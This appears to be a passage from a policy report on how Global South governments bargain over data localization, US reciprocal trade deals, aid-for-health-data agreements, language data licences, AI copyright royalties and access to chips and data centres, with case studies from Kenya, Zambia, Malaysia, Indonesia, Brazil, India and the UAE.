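Supporters of localization reply that these studies count the costs of keeping data in the country but leave out how it helps a government enforce its laws. An Indian expert committee led by the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna made this argument in 2018. Police who needed data from an American company often had to go through a slow treaty procedure, and American companies owned eight of the ten most visited websites in India. The committee also thought local data would help India develop its own AI industry.

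Storing data locally gives a government only partial legal control over it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store it. If an American cloud company keeps records in a Mumbai data centre, Indian police can obtain them more easily, but an American court can still order the company to hand them over. A government that wants exclusive control needs a provider outside US jurisdiction, or records encrypted with keys that the provider does not hold.

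Localization may also give people reason to fear their own government's control over their data. Vietnam's security ministry both enforces the country's localization rules and polices political speech online. Storing a dissident's messages in Vietnam makes them easier for the ministry to seize, a risk that economic estimates also leave out.

A 2025 joint study by the OECD and the WTO tried to account for customers' greater trust in companies when the law protects their data. It estimated that world GDP would fall by 4.5 percent if every country banned cross-border data flows, and by about 1 percent if every country removed all regulation of them, because people would trust foreign services less. Free transfers with safeguards produced the best result. This supports Brazil's conditional design over Nigeria's ban on routing payments abroad, though the result depends heavily on how much trust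 the model assumes regulation creates. The model also leaves out the value of bargaining power and of having local AI companies.

### Promises to the United States

A government may agree to limit its data localization law in exchange for access to a bigger market. The United States used the threat of tariffs to obtain such promises in 2025 and 2026. By February 2026 it had signed reciprocal trade agreements with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia, according to *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered*, a criticism of the agreements by the campaign group Public Citizen.

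In October 2025, Malaysia signed a reciprocal trade agreement with the United States. It promised to "ensure the transfer of data across trusted borders for the conduct of business," according to *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative. The word "trusted" gives Malaysia some room to refuse transfers to places it considers unsafe, though the United States would be very unlikely to accept being treated as one of them.

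Malaysia may lose more from its other digital commitments. It agreed not to impose digital services taxes and to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay into a domestic fund. It would also repeal or suspend an order that made internet providers send all their address lookups through local servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*. Taxes and fund payments raise money directly from foreign technology companies, which localization cannot do. Malaysia also cannot demand companies' source code before they can do business there, so it would find it harder to require inspection of an AI system as a condition of market access.

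Another clause requires Malaysia to consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would endanger essential American interests. Trade minister Tengku Zafrul Aziz told reporters that this did not give Washington a veto. "It is just consultation," he said (Malay Mail, 2025). He may be right legally, but consultation would give the United States early notice of a deal with China, for example, and time to threaten a tariff before Malaysia signed it.

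In return, the United States "shall apply a revised reciprocal tariff rate" to Malaysian goods, according to the text in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The rate was 19 percent, the same rate Indonesia got when it signed its own agreement on 19 February 2026. *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, by the law firm DFDL, reports that 1,819 kinds of Indonesian product would enter the United States tariff-free. Indonesia agreed to remove its own tariffs on more than 99 percent of American products and to support about $33 billion in purchases of American energy, farm goods and aircraft.

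Indonesia agreed to permit cross-border transfers of commercial data. It had already said in a July 2025 joint statement that it would recognize the United States as a country with adequate data protection, which would satisfy the main condition for transfers abroad in Indonesia's privacy law without any change in American law. Argentina made a similar promise in November 2025. DFDL reports that Indonesian officials told the public that Indonesia's commitment did not cover state data or sensitive security information.

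The data clause would change little at first for most private companies, since Regulation 71 already lets them store data abroad. It would mainly constrain future governments. If Indonesia later wanted to require AI companies to train on Indonesian customer data only in Indonesia, it would have to break or renegotiate the agreement. DFDL also describes a clause under which Indonesia would match some American trade restrictions and sanctions on other countries. If that clause were applied to Chinese technology, Indonesia would have fewer alternative suppliers, which could weaken its position with American cloud companies.

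### Agreements without a secure tariff

The day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorize the president to impose them. The Trump administration switched to a temporary surcharge under a different law, which capped it at 15 percent. An article in Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne publication, argued that Indonesia should not ratify the agreement, because countries that had conceded nothing would now pay the same rate. The Indonesian government wanted to go ahead with it anyway. Its cabinet secretary called the lower rate "mathematically better" but added "better safe than sorry," according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia-United States Agreement Continues Despite U.S Supreme Court Ruling on Tariffs*.

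The government had reason to be cautious. *Indonesia still seeks to ratify ART despite US trade probes* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that in March the United States opened investigations of 16 countries, including Indonesia, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US government to retaliate against foreign practices it finds unreasonable. When the temporary surcharge expired on 24 July, USTR imposed new duties under Section 301 after a separate investigation of forced labour in 60 economies. Indonesia got a rate of 10 percent instead of 12.5 percent because it had promised in the trade agreement to ban imports made with forced labour. That 2.5-point reduction is small compared with Indonesia's long list of concessions, though it has not yet had to carry most of them out.

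The Indonesian agreement is not yet in force. It takes effect 90 days after both governments confirm they have completed their domestic procedures, and Indonesia's parliament wants to review it first. In October, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described it as "proposed."

Malaysia's government said in July that it would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify its trade agreement with the United States (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). Five opposition members had sued over the agreement, and the government applied to have the case struck out (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026).

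Malaysian goods may still face US tariffs above 19 percent. On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed an additional tariff of up to 18 percent on them, saying that Malaysia contributes to excess production. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that USTR might raise this to 25 percent if it is not satisfied with the consultations and with Malaysia's commitments under the agreement. Only the 10 percent forced-labour duty applies so far, and the final rate is due in early 2027. Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reports that trade minister Johari Ghani told parliament the total could reach 28 percent and that the agreement had promised no more than 19. American officials could answer that the agreement limits only the "reciprocal" tariff and that Section 301 duties are separate.

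Williams (2026), in *US Section 301 Tariffs on Asia Explained, Up to 35%*, counts Malaysia among 14 economies that face proposed tariffs, 12 of them in Asia.

In the bargaining model, a threatened country makes concessions because a deal leaves it better off than refusing would. This holds only if the deal removes the threat. The Indonesian agreement has no binding arbitration and leaves the United States free to impose other tariffs. It also lets either side withdraw on 30 days' notice, which makes Indonesia's promises less permanent than critics sometimes suggest, but withdrawing is riskier for a smaller economy that depends on the American market.

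### Brazil's refusal

Brazil signed no reciprocal agreement and kept its digital rules. USTR opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil in July 2025 and ruled against it in June 2026. On 15 July 2026, after what USTR (2026) calls a year of extensive negotiations, it imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods. The grounds included digital trade, electronic payments, corruption, patents, ethanol and illegal deforestation.

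Brazil's data transfer rules do not seem to have been central to the case, although USTR complained about them when it opened it. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the United States Trade Representative determined content removal orders* names only two digital practices, which are orders to social media companies to take down posts and the preferential treatment of Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer accused Brazil of punishing American companies that refused to "censor political speech." Public Citizen's *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil's Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media* describes the same measures as a defence against political misinformation and a way to give more people access to banking.

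Pix is an unusual target because it is a public service that competes with American card companies. A government that builds a public AI service to compete with American chatbots could face a similar complaint. According to Bot Populi, USTR objected to locally built digital public goods in its annual reports on trade barriers even before the current competition over AI.

In November USTR proposed a specific tariff on Brazilian sugar and another 10 percent on finished aircraft. Greer said the tariffs were meant "to help bring Brazil to the table" (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026). Brazil replied that it would not give in to such threats (Europa Press, *EEUU esboza nuevos aranceles contra Brasil*, 2026).

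Brazil has so far faced a higher tariff than Malaysia on the affected goods, but it has kept the power to tax and regulate technology companies. This comparison could change in a few months if Malaysia's proposed tariff takes effect. Brazil could refuse more easily than most countries because it has a large home market and sells much of its soya and iron ore to China, while Malaysia depends heavily on exporting electronics.

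### Rules at the WTO and in Africa

In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew US support for binding rules on data transfers, localization and source code in the WTO's e-commerce talks because it wanted room to regulate technology companies at home. The agreement that about 80 other members settled on in 2024 contains no such rules, so countries that apply it among themselves, such as China, can keep their localization laws. India and South Africa have opposed adding the agreement to the WTO's rulebook, partly because not all members had agreed to negotiate it.

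The WTO dispute that matters most for revenue is over customs duties on electronic transmissions. Members have renewed a temporary ban on these duties since 1998, but they disagree about whether it covers the content of a transmission, such as a film or software, or only the act of sending it. If it covers content, the ban also prevents a government from charging duty on an AI model that a local company downloads. A 2019 paper from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated the lost revenue at about $10 billion a year for developing countries. OECD economists found that the amount was very small compared with total government revenue, and that consumers would pay much of any duty.

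Indonesia had prepared for customs duties on digital goods by creating tariff categories for software and other digital products, with the rate set at zero. In its 2025 joint statement with the United States, it agreed to abolish the categories and to support a permanent ban on such duties at the WTO. Malaysia also promised to support a ban. The United States used these bilateral deals to win support for a rule it could not get Brazil to accept in the multilateral talks.

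African governments are writing their own digital trade rules. The African Union adopted a Digital Trade Protocol to the African Continental Free Trade Area in February 2024, and it takes effect once 22 states have ratified it. It requires members to allow data transfers for digital trade among themselves and bars them from requiring companies from other member states to use local computing facilities. Exceptions allow restrictions for legitimate public policy and essential security reasons. Kenya could probably use these exceptions to defend its rule on election data, but Nigeria might have more trouble defending its ban on routing payments abroad if a Ghanaian payment company complained.

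The protocol would limit each government's power to demand its own data centre. In exchange, a company could serve several countries from one site, which would make it easier to afford AI chips. Whether this helps African companies more than American ones depends partly on how strictly the members define an African company, since a foreign cloud company can set up a subsidiary in Nairobi.

The protocol also lets members charge customs duties on digital products based on their origin, as Bot Populi points out, so they could tax foreign software and exempt African software. A permanent WTO ban on such duties or a promise to the United States like Indonesia's would prevent this. An African government that made such a promise would give up a source of revenue and weaken the common position before the protocol had been tested.

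## Negotiations over particular datasets: health records, biometrics and languages

A localization law applies to every company that handles a certain kind of data. Governments and communities can also negotiate over a single collection, such as a ministry's health records or a radio station's recordings. Developers cannot simply download these collections, but the outcome of negotiations has still depended heavily on what else the holder needed from the buyer.

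### Health records in exchange for aid

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main US aid agency, and began offering governments five-year health agreements instead. Each government that signs promises to spend more of its own money on health and to share data. By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed, according to Think Global Health.

In its standard draft, the United States asked for 25 years of data in return for five years of funding or less. Nation, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that the draft for Kenya also covered physical specimens and the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. The United States had left the World Health Organization (WHO), through which it used to receive such material. Under the standard draft, a country that failed to share could lose the whole agreement.

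Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The United States committed $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million. Kenya got better data terms than those in the draft. Its data-sharing agreement runs for seven years, according to People Daily, and its government told Devex that it had not signed a specimen-sharing agreement. Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya* reports that Kenya could stop sharing if the United States cut its funding.

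Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, describe further protections. Kenya keeps ownership of the data, its law prevails in a conflict, and it withholds records of individuals "to the maximum extent practical." But they argue that Kenya has no clear way to check how the United States uses the data or to make the United States delete the data, so Kenya's ownership may be only symbolic.

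Maleche and Wafula work for KELIN, a Kenyan health rights group that campaigned over the agreement. KELIN's *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), published with other organizations, says the agreement leaves unclear whether Kenya combines patients' records into totals before sending them or American systems do so afterwards. If American systems do it, individual records would leave the country even if officials in Washington saw only totals. Susan Burns, who headed the US embassy in Nairobi, told Semafor that the agreement only put existing policies in writing and that all shared data would be aggregated.

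### Whether the agreements allow AI training

Accounts of the Kenyan agreement do not list AI training among its purposes. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) presents the American need for training data as a motive for the deals, but cites no clause that permits such use. In the JURIST commentary *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), the legal scholar Shirley Genga finds no provisions on AI in the agreement and considers this a gap, because AI can help identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

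Legal experts disagree about what this silence means. Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, argue that the agreement neither authorizes nor explicitly prohibits using Kenyan pathogen data for purposes beyond health cooperation, so the data could end up in an AI training dataset. Maleche and colleagues read the limits more strictly and conclude that the United States may use the data only for the health programme. On their reading, an American company could not train a commercial chatbot on the data, but a model that predicts outbreaks might still be allowed, since the permitted activities include disease surveillance and analytics.

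The data would also have to suit the model. Monthly counts of malaria cases in each district could help train a forecasting system, but a company that wants to detect tuberculosis in X-rays needs the images themselves.

Other countries' agreements may offer companies more. At least nine African countries have promised to send data and specimens within five days of a request, according to *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026). The US government says it can then pass them to up to ten American organizations outside government to develop diagnostics and treatments. A company that uses AI to design drugs might qualify, though the stated purpose is to develop medical products, not AI models in general.

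### The Kenyan court case

The Consumer Federation of Kenya (COFEK) and Senator Okiya Omtatah challenged the agreement within days. The High Court suspended data sharing on 11 December 2025 and the whole agreement eight days later. According to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026), COFEK argued that once the data had gone abroad, Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall them or oversee their use.

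The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. The government had told the judges that the suspension threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans. allAfrica reports that the judges agreed that some patients could die without treatment and feared that the money might go elsewhere before the appeal ended. Dependence on aid therefore weakened the challengers' position in court as well as the government's position in the negotiations. Because one agreement covered both medicine and data, suspending the agreement to protect the data would have put the medicine at risk.

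On 8 December 2026, High Court judge Patricia Nyaundi annulled both the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement. She found that the government had violated Article 10 of the constitution by failing to ensure public participation, according to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026). She refused the government's request to suspend the ruling for 30 days so that it could consult diplomats and legislators (ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026)).

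According to KELIN, the ruling rests on how the government made the agreements, so Kenya could perhaps sign similar data terms after a proper consultation. The government may also appeal. For almost seven months before the ruling, the earlier orders did not block data sharing, and a Kenyan court cannot retrieve any data Kenya sent in that time.

### Zimbabwe's refusal and Zambia's delay

Zimbabwe turned down a similar offer, worth $365 million according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). Nick Mangwana, a senior information official, said the United States wanted biological resources and data for many years without guaranteeing Zimbabweans access to any resulting vaccines or treatments. He said it was also not offering its own disease data in return. The US embassy has disputed the government's account of the deal.

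The United States stopped its health programmes in Zimbabwe at the end of September 2026, after the Zimbabwean government rejected a memorandum of understanding. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *A data-sharing clause derailed US-Zimbabwe health talks* that data sharing was one reason for the rejection. US ambassador Pamela Tremont said in ZimLive's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026) that more than 95 percent of Zimbabweans with HIV were receiving treatment. The government must now find other ways to pay for the services that American money supported.

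Zimbabwe also lost health aid when it refused, much as refusal brings a tariff in the bargaining example. A ministry in this position may have to accept poor terms however valuable its records are. Alberto Lemma, a researcher at the think tank ODI Global, told African Business that African countries lose nothing by keeping their data, because they are no worse off than before. This would be true if the data were negotiated separately from the aid. Lemma also proposed that African countries negotiate together and ask for AI tools or cheaper access to models. This would help only if they could also replace the aid or persuade the United States to negotiate over it separately.

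Zambia was even more dependent on the United States, which paid for 84 percent of its HIV programme in 2024 (Cullinan, 2026, *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*). The US government also wanted better access to Zambia's minerals. In a leaked memo, State Department officials advised showing a willingness to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale."

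Zambia held out for ten months before signing a health funding agreement with the United States on 8 October 2026. It signed after the United States agreed to remove the clauses on specimens and patient data. The United States will provide $1.52 billion over five years and Zambia $975 million. Al Mouahidi (2026) reports in *Zambia secures $1.5bn US health funding after revising data-sharing terms* that Zambia must still share the information needed to monitor the programmes.

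Zambia's copper may explain why it did better than Zimbabwe. Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, notes that Zambia, Africa's second-largest copper producer, got better terms than its neighbours and still has a minerals deal to settle with Washington, which gave the United States a reason to keep talking. But American interest in the copper may also have caused much of the delay, and the United States could try to use the minerals talks to recover what it gave up on data. Zambian ministers disagree on whether minerals were part of the original offer. The health minister said no draft mentioned them, while the foreign minister said Zambia had insisted on separating minerals from the health deal.

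Smaller countries without Zambia's copper also obtained changes. Public Citizen's *"America First" Global Health Agreements* compares nine signed agreements with the standard US draft. Every country whose specimen-sharing term is known reduced it from 25 years to five, seven or ten, and most also shortened the term for data sharing. Lesotho removed the penalty for failing to share specimens. The United States may have given up little in these changes, especially if 25 years was only an opening demand. Munga and Mosero report that Senegal got a public statement that its agreement gives the United States no access to private patient data. This suggests that the dispute in Kenya made American negotiators more careful elsewhere.

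### Iris scans in Kenya

Whereas a health ministry can negotiate for a whole population, Worldcoin, a project run by the company Tools for Humanity, dealt with Kenyans one at a time. It gave people cryptocurrency, worth about $50 in 2023, for letting a metal sphere called the Orb scan their eyes. The company, co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, uses the scans to give each person a digital ID proving that they are human and not an AI system. About 300,000 Kenyans took part. One person who demanded more would have had no effect on the price, because the company could scan the next person in the queue.

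The Kenyan government suspended the project in August 2023. In May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, the High Court ruled that the company had broken the Data Protection Act. The court found that the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks and that consent obtained with a cryptocurrency payment was not valid. It ordered the company to delete the Kenyan biometric data within seven days, under the supervision of the data protection commissioner, and prohibited further collection or processing.

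No independent technical audit of the deletion appears to be public. A regulator can inspect servers and ask for a signed statement, but it cannot easily rule out a copy held elsewhere. Deletion also would not change any model already trained on the images. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that the company had trained its recognition algorithms on scans from early volunteers, many of them in poorer countries. Kenya's court could stop a practice it found illegal, but the people scanned got no share in the company and no say in how its system works.

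### Licences for language recordings

Some communities have tried to set terms for the use of their data before anyone copies it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, is based in a rich country, New Zealand, but African projects have drawn on its approach. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Lionbridge, an American data company, offered to pay $45 an hour for Māori recordings. Te Hiku refused and built its own speech recognition system.

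Te Hiku's licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Users need permission, their projects must benefit Māori people, and uses such as surveillance are prohibited. Unlike a one-time payment, these terms give the community influence over what others build.

Two newer African licences distinguish between local and foreign users. Researchers associated with the University of Pretoria helped develop one of them, the Nwulite Obodo licence. A group including the South African company Lelapa AI created the other, the Esethu framework, and first used it for a small collection of isiXhosa speech. African Next Voices took the more common approach of releasing its data openly. With $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, its teams recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

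| Licence or project | Who can use the data freely | What a foreign company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's licence | Projects that Te Hiku approves | Get permission and show a benefit to Māori |
| Nwulite Obodo | Users in Africa and other developing countries, if they credit the source | Agree on a benefit in return, such as money or support for local research |
| Esethu | African users | Pay for commercial use, with the money going toward more data collection |
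| African Next Voices | Anyone | Follow ordinary open-licence terms |

No large AI developer appears to have paid under either African licence. Both licences are new, and the collections are small compared with the datasets used to train commercial speech models. A community would also struggle to prove that a company had trained on its recordings, and might then have to sue in an American court, where the company could argue that training is fair use.

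Even a well-enforced licence gives less bargaining power when the developer can find other recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on audio from the web. Its paper lists 1,381 hours labelled as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. Software assigned the language labels, so some of the audio may not have been Māori. Te Hiku could still offer accurate transcripts and consenting speakers, but it could not stop OpenAI from building a product for its language.

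Supporters of open releases argue that fees may lead developers to skip a language. A student in Kisumu can also download an open dataset without negotiating. The developers of the African licences reply that large foreign companies gain the most from open data because they have the most computing power. Charging only those companies is meant to address both concerns, but, as with the African trade protocol, a foreign company might qualify for free access through a local subsidiary. If one project gives away recordings of a language, developers also have less reason to pay another project for them.

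### Royalties in India and Brazil

A licence cannot help much with books and articles that developers have already copied. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's industry department proposed making developers pay for them instead. Developers could train without permission on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to. Once they earned money from the model, they would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to creators. A government-appointed committee would set the rate.

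This is a compulsory licence, because the owner of a work cannot refuse to license it. It would work even for text copied years ago, since India's leverage would come from controlling access to a huge market. The committee wanted developers to pay for past training as well.

The amounts for individual writers could be small. If a developer had revenue of $1 billion and the rate were 1 percent, it would pay $10 million, or $10 per work if the money were divided equally among a million works. The central body would also have to decide whether to pay more for a bestselling novel than for a railway timetable, and nobody can reliably measure how much either contributed to a model.

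Nasscom, the main association of Indian technology companies, dissented from the proposal. It wanted the law to allow training without payment unless the owner had opted out, and warned that royalties would burden developers. The burden would be heaviest for start-ups, which have less money for legal compliance than Google or OpenAI. Some creators and publishers objected because they would lose the right to refuse permission. A newspaper that could have negotiated a good price on its own might also get less from a standard rate.

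Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, would leave copyright owners more control. Developers would have to disclose which protected works they used, owners could forbid the use of their works, and commercial developers would have to pay for the works they used. Payments would depend partly on the developer's size. Research bodies, libraries and some other institutions could use works for non-commercial purposes without paying.

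Brazil's approach should suit a large broadcaster or record company, which can threaten to withhold its catalogue. It offers less to a poet whose work makes no noticeable difference to a model, unless an association negotiates for many poets at once. India's approach would pay the poet automatically, but the broadcaster could no longer withhold its catalogue. Both would leave out people whose contribution has no clear copyright owner, such as speakers of a language whose literature is mainly oral.

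Neither proposal appears to have produced payments by late 2026. India would need to amend its Copyright Act and does not appear to have done so. In Brazil, the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on the bill at the start of 2026. Most of the payments would come from American companies, so either government could face a trade complaint like the one over Brazil's Pix payment system.

### Agreements that stay secret

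The best-documented cases reached a court, a parliament or a newspaper. Even the health agreements, which governments signed in public ceremonies, are hard to compare. According to Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, the US State Department posted the main texts of several agreements and some specimen-sharing agreements, but not the data-sharing agreements. Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* describes five texts as only "briefly posted" in March 2026. Public Citizen sued to obtain more. Its comparison of nine agreements covers a quarter of the countries that had signed by November, and the others may have received better or worse terms.

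Private deals leave even less evidence. A hospital that sells scans to an AI company, or a broadcaster that licenses its archive, usually has no duty to publish the price, and if the talks fail, they may never become public. The lack of known payments for African language data therefore does not prove that nobody has paid. Similarly, the publicity around Zambia does not show how often governments get clauses removed. Secrecy also puts later sellers at a disadvantage, because a company that has bought data from ten hospitals knows what each of them accepted and the eleventh hospital does not.

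## Negotiations over data centres, chips and access to models

Governments and companies usually announce data centre deals, which makes them easier to follow than private sales of data. An announcement typically gives the electricity a site could use when finished and the money its backers hope to spend over many years. Both figures can be many times larger than the capacity built and the money spent so far.

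### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which some writers count in the Global South despite its wealth, has won better access to advanced chips than most countries. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, would use 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco among the partners. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed in return to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

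Press reports from May 2025 described a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest, so even the UAE would own only a minority of the computing power it hosted.

Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, are complete. That is a fifth of the first phase and 4 percent of the planned campus. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Reuters reports that officials now want to spread the later phases across the country, with air defences and some underground sites.

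In July 2026 the US Commerce Department let the UAE government and a list of approved companies import AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies on the list. The only Emirati companies are G42 and Core42. The rule itself, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), justifies the change by citing the UAE's help in the US military operation against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, contributions that very few countries could make.

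The two Emirati companies may not keep this status beyond nine months, a short time compared with the decades a data centre building lasts. They have to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, presumably by moving their headquarters or ownership, or apply again. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, their approval expires automatically that day unless the department gives notice.

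The UAE also invests in the companies that want its sites. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Private ties may also have mattered. In 2025 the New York Times reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund with the same chairman as G42, had used a cryptocurrency from a Trump family business in a $2 billion deal during the chip talks. The newspaper found no evidence that the two sides explicitly traded one deal for the other.

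### India's market and its subsidized chips

India has subsidised computing for its own researchers instead of bargaining for a share of someone else's. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Private cloud companies in India buy the chips, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the rent for start-ups, universities and public bodies. The first tender secured about 18,000 graphics processors, and by the end of 2025 the government reported more than 38,000. Users pay an average of about 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour per processor, well below usual commercial prices.

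The chips are mainly American, and the pool is small by the standards of frontier developers. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi could power 100,000 of Nvidia's latest processors, at about two kilowatts per chip including cooling.

Foreign companies are planning much larger sites in India. In late 2025 Google promised $15 billion over five years for a data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, in the state of Andhra Pradesh, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion by 2029. Most of this capacity does not exist yet. India made most of the concessions, although its huge market should give it a strong position. Andhra Pradesh offered Google cheap land and subsidized power and water. In February 2026 the national government proposed to exempt foreign cloud companies until 2047 from tax on income from serving customers abroad from Indian data centres. The public terms of the Google and Microsoft plans do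 not reserve any share of computing for Indian users.

Indian states have less bargaining power because they compete with one another for investment. Google needs to be in India to serve Indians quickly, but it could choose a state other than Andhra Pradesh. Only the national government could use access to the whole Indian market as leverage, by setting common terms for every state, and it wanted investment more than a share of the chips.

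### Johor's Chinese customers

Malaysia offered land, electricity and a location next to Singapore, where data centres have little room to expand. Most of the resulting boom has been in the state of Johor. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. In all of 2021, it approved RM1.25 billion of investment in data centres.

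Official figures make the cluster look larger than it is. The trade minister, Johari Ghani, said in November that Malaysia's 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. This is more than peninsular Malaysia's peak electricity use, so it must include power that operators have reserved but are not using. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, puts capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and cites industry estimates that about half of it serves the Chinese market.

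Chinese customers came to Malaysia because of US export controls. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed a licence to buy advanced American chips anywhere in the world, a requirement the Commerce Department repeated in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). But these companies could still rent the same chips from a data centre in Johor. Malaysia did not require operators to name their users, but Nvidia asked for some information about customers and capped Chinese business at 49 percent of what its cloud partners offered.

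Malaysia has won some terms from operators. In late 2025 the state of Johor stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water. But Malaysia has not required operators in general to reserve computing capacity for its own universities or companies.

### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold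 equals about 760 H100s. A Chinese retailer could run a chatbot below this threshold, but a frontier developer could not train a new model within it. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions." They can keep their current chips but may not get the next generation.

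A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the US government considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal in these countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if exporters file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore install these chips at a site in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one. Over time, this should give American companies control of more of Malaysia's computing capacity.

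Cooperating with the United States did not protect countries from this rule. Malaysia and Indonesia had promised in trade agreements with the United States to make many changes to their digital policies, and Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group. They received the same treatment as Brazil, which had refused a trade agreement.

The effects on Malaysia began before the rule was final. Investors expected tighter controls, and bankers told Teoh that about half of financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value within a week. Its group rents space to a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that this subsidiary ran Nvidia chips at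 a YTL site for the Chinese company Alibaba.

Malaysia's government did not retaliate. Johari said operators should comply with the US rule (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)) and asked the US government to clarify how it applies to services for third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia told data centres not to host them. It had little choice, since the US government has threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

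Johor's data-centre landlords could previously bargain by making Chinese and American customers compete. One anonymous source, a former manager of a Malaysian project, told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity companies have signed for in South-east Asia may never appear. Sites that serve social media or online shopping may do better, partly because the rule exempts recommendation systems. Operators say demand still exceeds supply. If so, American customers could fill much of the space, but they would know that landlords had fewer other bidders.

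### Kenya's power and Cassava's chips

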